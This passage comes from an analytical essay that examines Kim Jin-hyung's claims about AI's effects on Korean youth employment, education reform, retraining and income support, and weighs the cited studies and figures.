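Chang writes that companies in Korea that expect AI to improve are already hiring fewer new people, and that young Koreans face a "severe employment crisis" whatever AI may do for an ageing country in the long run. Such expectations can reduce hiring even where the software can't yet do the work. This claim doesn't establish how much of the crisis comes from AI and how much from a weak economy or older problems in the Korean job market.

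The insurance studies are poorly suited to settling whether AI hurts young workers in particular. Noh and colleagues' sample of individuals includes only people who already had a job in 2019, when someone aged 24 in 2024 was 19. Their comparison of occupations does include newcomers, but it groups everyone under 40 together as young and finds no significant effect. A fall in employment among recent graduates could easily go undetected in such a broad group. Bang found a weakly significant fall in young people's employment with Webb's index and none with Felten's. The estimates for older workers on Webb's index are also negative, though smaller, so this isn't firm evidence of a particular effect on the young.

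Noh and colleagues describe a 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent relative to other workers. By August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 percent. The effect on beginners might be larger in Korea, which has different hiring practices and stronger job protection, because employers who cannot easily dismiss people have more reason to be careful about hiring them.

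### Where would the supervisors come from?

Kim expects people to keep verifying AI's work, which takes experience. Accountants learn to notice suspicious entries by making thousands of ordinary ones. If software makes the ordinary entries, employers have less reason to hire the beginners who would have gained enough experience to check AI's work in the 2030s.

Interviews in the Korean finance industry fit this worry closely. Noh and colleagues found that the share of juniors doing simple work was shrinking, while firms increasingly preferred senior people who could supervise and take responsibility for the result. In call centres, automated systems handle many of the simple enquiries, so staff get longer and harder calls and new agents have fewer easy ones to learn on.

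Chang describes an electronics company that cut its quality inspectors from between 20 and 30 to two or three after introducing AI. Existing workers moved up to managing the AI and analysing data, as Kim predicts, but they had learned to recognise defects in the inspection jobs that have now mostly gone. Game and webtoon studios need fewer designers with three to six years of experience, while lead designers use AI themselves or pass work to students who are good with it. Students can still get work there, but they have fewer mid-level jobs to move into.

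However, Noh and colleagues found Korean start-ups that hire promising beginners and train them in-house because they can't compete with large companies for experienced AI staff. They also cite an American study in which companies that adopted AI employed more juniors and fewer middle managers, though its data came from before generative AI spread. AI may also shorten training. In the customer support experiment by Brynjolfsson's team, the weakest agents improved most with an AI assistant, but that doesn't show they could tell when the assistant was wrong.

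Other companies may not adopt the start-ups' solution on their own. A company that trains a beginner for five years pays the whole cost, and a competitor can then hire that person away. So each company would rather others did the training, even if all of them will need experienced people later.

If AI became good enough to check its own work, a shortage of supervisors would do little harm, but Kim would be wrong that supervising AI is the job that remains for people. If he is right, employers will have to keep hiring beginners, even though software could already do their work more cheaply.

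## What Kim proposes for education, retraining and income

Kim's remedies predate generative AI. In June 2016 he wrote two columns for the same issue of SPRi's monthly magazine, one on young people's jobs and one on turning the AI age into a utopia. He wrote that AI would now eliminate well-paid intellectual jobs such as accounting and journalism, and cited forecasts that more than half of existing jobs would disappear within ten years. Job losses have come nowhere near that level.

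Kim thought the main cause of youth unemployment was that education doesn't teach the skills a new economy needs. His own figures give some reason to doubt this. Korea's youth unemployment rate was 10.5 percent, below the OECD average of 13.9, but only 26.2 percent of young Koreans had jobs, compared with an average of 39.7. Kim attributed the low employment rate partly to students who delay graduating until they find work, but those students have already had the education. If employers have few openings, better teaching mostly changes who gets them, unless the graduates go on to start companies or attract new investment.

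### Software classes in schools

By April 2019 Kim wanted software classes to be the starting point for reforming Korean education as a whole. He wanted pupils to develop creativity, critical thinking, communication and cooperation through projects. In the approach his 2016 column describes, a team of pupils picks a real-life problem, finds out which technology could solve it, learns that technology and builds something with it. Pupils could do the same in chemistry, but software is cheap to build and they find out quickly whether it works.

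To show why pupils need this, Kim quoted a claim that 65 percent of children now entering primary school will have jobs that don't exist yet. He credited the New York Times of August 2011 and named no study. The claim comes from a column by Virginia Heffernan, who took the figure from the American scholar Cathy Davidson and wrote only that 65 percent "may" end up in such work. In 2017 the BBC looked for the research behind the figure and found none.

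The 65 percent figure also depends on what counts as a new job. Running a company's social media could count as a job that didn't exist in 2000 or as a marketing job with new tools. SPRi's 2016 forecast put new occupations in five fields at about 1 percent of Korean jobs. Other fields would add to that, but it is far below 65 percent. Kim doesn't really need the figure, because pupils have good reason to learn to adapt even if only a tenth of them end up in new occupations.

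In the same talk, Kim called compulsory software classes and the "software-centred universities" Korea's most successful IT policies. He had promoted both as SPRi's director. It was too early to judge the classes. According to *대학 교양교육으로서의 컴퓨팅사고와 프로그래밍* by Kim Jae-kyung (2018) of Yonsei University, middle schools began phasing in at least 34 hours in 2018, and primary schools did not have to offer their 17 hours until 2019. These totals cover each whole stage of school, so the requirement comes to 51 hours over nine years, or about one lesson a week for a year and a half.

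Kim later partly withdrew this praise in an interview as a college president, saying he regretted that software education in schools wasn't working properly and wished he had pushed for a law to support it. The main difficulty is finding teachers. The government planned to retrain existing staff to teach the new subject, which Kim thought would be hard, and requests for more software teachers met resistance because pupil numbers were falling. He proposed instead that schools hire developers returning from a career break, or computing graduates of two-year colleges, as practical-skills teachers after they had taken courses in education. His own college trained such graduates, so he had an interest in the idea, but it is his most concrete proposal on jobs and it addresses a real shortage.

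SPRi's February 2026 review of AI education describes that shortage. The newer curriculum recommends doubling the hours to 34 in primary school and 68 in middle school, but schools can fit them into free-choice periods, so provision may vary widely. In September 2024, 14 of Korea's 17 regional education offices averaged fewer than one computing teacher per school. Some teachers travel between schools, and teachers of other subjects often take the class.

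Park, Han and colleagues (2023) surveyed 300 teachers for *인공지능 인재양성 및 재직자 훈련 시스템 구축 방안*, a study by the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training. The teachers said their own lack of skill was the biggest problem in AI education. Park and colleagues also found that primary, middle and high schools teach much the same introductory material, so pupils rarely get past the basics. These findings don't show whether the classes made pupils more creative or employable, and 51 hours is probably too little to improve either much.

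The universities have better numbers, but these count graduates and show little about what the graduates learned. SPRi reports that over ten years the software-centred universities produced 58,782 graduates in software and 40,390 who combined it with another field. Each university can receive up to 15 billion won over eight years. Some of the graduates would have studied computing anyway, but SPRi doesn't estimate how many.

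Yonsei's course is an example of basic computing for students of every subject. They had two hours of theory and two of programming practice each week, and finished the course with a team project. Students rated the first semester at 86.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 83.6 for the university's courses in general. The score combines their own ratings of satisfaction, effort, knowledge gained and problem-solving. Nobody tested whether students in fields such as history or biology still used what they had learned two years later.

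### The 2026 plan for universities

In March 2026 Kim listed coding, foreign languages and technical proficiency among the skills that AI agents have taken over from universities. This is awkward for someone who had campaigned for software education for decades. He could answer that the projects were always meant to teach problem-solving through code. That answer is fair for his 2016 column, but less so for a policy whose progress was measured in hours of software lessons.

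Kim now says that calculating fast, memorising a lot and following set procedures are losing value. He says the abilities gaining value are defining problems, working with AI, making judgements and taking responsibility for them, and coping with complexity.

He also thinks a degree no longer proves much about its holder, because students submit essays and code that AI wrote and professors rely on AI for marking and feedback. He writes that employers are turning to practical skills and that a portfolio of work done with AI is replacing the diploma. Kim offers no hiring data for this last claim. A portfolio also has the same weakness as an essay, since an employer can't easily tell how much of it the applicant understood.

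Team projects using real data from industry would replace most lectures. Professors would design questions instead of explaining answers. Marks would depend less on exam scores and more on discussion, reflection, finished work and how a student arrived at a design. Some problems would have no model answer, and students would have to explain why they chose their solution.

Having students explain their choices is the best part of the plan, because an explanation is hard to fake in conversation. But a professor who talks to each of 120 students for 15 minutes needs 30 hours for a single assignment. Kim doesn't say who would do this work, and handing it to AI would bring back the problem he complains about.

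Nam (2026), in *Universities must rethink curricula instead of restricting students' use of AI*, reports a talk by Choi Jae-boong of Sungkyunkwan University, who favours the same four skills that Kim listed in 2016: creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration. The technology has changed greatly since then, so these skills may be durable, but the list is also general enough to fit almost any technology.

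Kim's slides contain no target, timetable or budget. By contrast, in Financial News' *Beyond Using AI to Becoming 'AI Natives'... Start by Changing University Education* (2026), Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University, urges universities to move at least 10 percent of their teaching to AI-based formats right away.

### The heat island exercise

Kim gives one three-step worked example about urban heat islands, the parts of a city that stay warmer than the surrounding countryside.

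1. Students use GPT to set out what a heat island is, what causes it and which variables matter, such as ground temperature and the share of green space.
2. They build a simulation in MATLAB or PyTorch, two programming tools, to predict how the heat will spread over time.
3. They use GPT again to summarise the results and draft a policy proposal, for example to plant more of the city centre.

The exercise is meant to combine the two kinds of AI that Kim distinguishes. Generative AI handles the open-ended writing at the start and end, and analytical methods produce the numbers in between. To complete it, a student must work from a question to a recommendation, which few exams require.

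But on Kim's slide, GPT does the parts that he says belong to people. The first step is "problem definition" with GPT and the last is interpretation with GPT, so a student could follow the steps without defining or judging anything.

Suppose, for example, that the students use GPT's estimate that each additional percentage point of green space cools their city by 0.1°C, when the true figure is 0.03°C. A simulation that raises green space from 10 to 20 percent will then predict 1°C of cooling instead of 0.3°C. The policy note will overstate the benefit more than threefold, even though the code runs without an error and the summary matches the simulation.

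To catch this, students would have to compare the simulation with measured temperatures and know enough physics to find 0.1°C suspicious. They would also have to make choices that a simulation can't settle, such as whether to plant the trees where they cool the most ground or where elderly people live without air conditioning. A teacher could make this a very good exercise by including all of these steps.

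KAIST's new president, Bae Choong-sik, has a plan that deals with the missing physics. Jeong (2026) reports in *'Beyond Now' 외친 배충식 KAIST 총장 "AI에 지배당해선 안 돼"* that Bae wants three levels of courses: some without AI, some that use it, and some in which students design it. In basic science and the humanities, students would first learn to think, write and debate for themselves. Kim also wants students to understand concepts, but he doesn't explain in his slides how they would do so if AI is their partner from the first step. Bae's sequence seems more sensible, although KAIST hasn't yet put it into practice.

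### Retraining adults

University reform does not help mid-career workers, such as a 45-year-old bookkeeper. In April 2019, Kim doubted that people could acquire entirely different abilities every ten years, and that doubt applies to these workers.

How much retraining people would need depends on how literally Kim means "entirely different". A bookkeeper who learns to check AI's entries keeps most of what 20 years of work have taught, but one who becomes a nurse loses almost all of it. If every change that large took two years of full-time study, five of them would take up ten years of a working life. Kim gives no evidence that such large changes will be typical, or that they will come every ten years.

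In the college interview he is more hopeful. He says that retraining workers is important and that preparing people for changing jobs is a national duty. He doesn't describe a programme or say what one would cost, who would pay or how long it would last. In the same interview he says it is difficult to retrain teaching staff for a new subject. Those staff have education, secure jobs and a government that wants them to switch, whereas a laid-off clerk has at most the last of these advantages.

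Some Korean programmes get good results with beginners. SPRi's review cites a placement rate of 84.8 percent for the first seven intakes of 42 Seoul, a government-backed programming school where students learn from projects and from one another. About half of its students had not studied computing before. Software Maestro, an advanced mentoring programme, reports that 91.3 percent of its trainees found work or started a company. But the people in both programmes chose demanding courses and were presumably already keen and able. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to know how many would have found good jobs anyway.

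American coding bootcamps are an older comparison. In the June 2016 issue that carried Kim's columns, his SPRi colleague Kong Young-il reported that 66 percent of 2015 graduates found full-time jobs, with an average pay rise of 38 percent. The courses lasted 6 to 28 weeks and cost about $12,000. Students often had to study 70 to 80 hours a week, which rules out most people with another job or small children. They were also learning to write code that employers badly needed at the time, and AI now writes much of it.

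The evidence on retraining workers who stay in their occupation is mixed. Park and colleagues surveyed 100 employees of companies in AI education, and 50.5 percent said that AI retraining had helped their performance. Only 30.5 percent were satisfied with it, even though people in that industry should be among the easiest to train. UNIST runs a more practical programme, in which engineers from manufacturers bring real problems and solve them with professors and graduate students. More than 500 people from 250 companies have taken part since 2021. The format looks promising, but it will be hard to expand to millions of workers because it needs professors and graduate mentors.

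None of these figures covers the older workers Kim worries about most, those whose occupations are disappearing. In its review, SPRi recommends that the government provide job-transition programmes for people in occupations that AI is likely to replace, and AI courses for older, poorer and less skilled workers, but it gives no results for either. Kim's doubt from 2019 is therefore still reasonable. His later optimism is based mostly on the historical pattern that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, which doesn't guarantee that the people who lose their jobs will get the new ones.

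### Who gets the money

An adult student goes without a wage even when the course is free, so income is part of the retraining problem, but Kim mostly discusses it separately, as a question of inequality.

In the 2016 columns, Kim expected companies to invest in cheap, reliable AI instead of hiring, and the gap between a tiny group of high earners and everyone else to widen. He considered this unavoidable. He thought the wealth could still create a utopia if society shared it with the people AI had displaced, and that the working week might fall from 40 hours to 10 or even 5. But he warned that welfare beyond what productivity can support is destructive, and gave the collapse of communism as his example.

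Kim doesn't explain how the sharing would work. Someone who goes from 40 hours a week to 10 at the same hourly wage loses three quarters of their income. To make up the loss, they would need four times the hourly pay or money from another source. Kim pointed to large donations by Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, and suggested that polarisation might not be a problem if the rich gave like this, but workers can't rely on voluntary donations for a regular income.

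He also hoped for what he called "solution capitalism", in which knowledge is the scarce resource and gains value when people share it, making savage competition unnecessary. In the column on youth jobs, however, he wrote that information technology leads to winner-takes-all markets. Both can be true of the same company, which may publish its software freely but keep its customers and data to itself, in which case sharing knowledge does little to spread income.

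In his April 2019 slides, Kim returns to inequality and says that the top 1 percent "own" 18 percent. The chart beside this claim shows shares of income, not wealth, and the text doesn't name a country. Kim then asks whether a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, is the solution, and what "universal" means. He contrasts it with universal basic services, the free provision of essentials such as health care, education or transport, but endorses neither.

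The choice between basic services and cash matters for retraining. Basic services could cover the course and the bus fare, but not the rent. Cash could help with the rent, but paying everyone is expensive even if each payment is small. Giving each of Korea's roughly 52 million people 300,000 won a month would cost about 187 trillion won a year, and that would be too little to live on while studying full-time. An allowance only for people in retraining, which Kim doesn't discuss, would cost far less in total and could give each person much more.

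Another speaker at SPRi's October 2019 conference, SPRi researcher Kim Jun-yeon, did propose a way to fund income support. Customers and workers on digital platforms would each pay a small percentage on top of every transaction, and the platform would collect the money and pass it on to workers who lose their income. At a combined 2 percent, a 10,000-won delivery would contribute 200 won. The scheme would cover only platform workers, and probably not generously.

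### The AI divide and regulation

At the same conference Kim Jin-hyung warned that the gap between people with and without digital technology was becoming an "AI divide" between groups that adopt AI quickly and groups that don't. He put the warning on a slide about the industrial revolution and the shifting balance of wealth between East and West, so he was evidently thinking of countries as well as people. He proposed that everyone should understand what AI can do and use it actively, with support from a national strategy.

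Cheap chatbots have since made basic access much easier, but people still differ in skill and in what their employers allow. The customer support experiment suggests that AI can narrow gaps among people who all have the same tool, but it did not measure the gap between them and workers at a company that never bought it. Kim is referring to that second gap, and the AI courses that SPRi's review recommends for people outside large companies are a sensible response to it.

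Kim also proposes deregulation. In April 2019 he called Korea a kingdom of regulation, where established businesses keep newcomers out, and wrote that 40.9 percent of the world's 100 best-funded business models could not operate there. The figure is probably a share of the money invested in them, since a count out of 100 would give a whole number. In October he urged parliament to relax the rules on personal data and suggested allowing telemedicine for his proposed elderly-care business in Gwangju.

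Kim is surely right that new jobs need new companies and that incumbents have a strong incentive to keep them out. But the rules that protect incumbents also protect their workers. If Korea opened its taxi market, passengers would immediately pay less, but drivers who had borrowed money to buy a licence would lose money just as quickly. The new jobs might go to programmers in another city. Deregulation therefore makes retraining and income support more urgent, and these are the parts of his plan that he has worked out least.

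Deregulation could also weaken the role he wants to keep for people. A law that requires a doctor to sign a diagnosis protects doctors from competition but also ensures that a person answers for mistakes. A company selling diagnostic software would call that law a barrier to innovation. Kim doesn't say which such rules he would keep.
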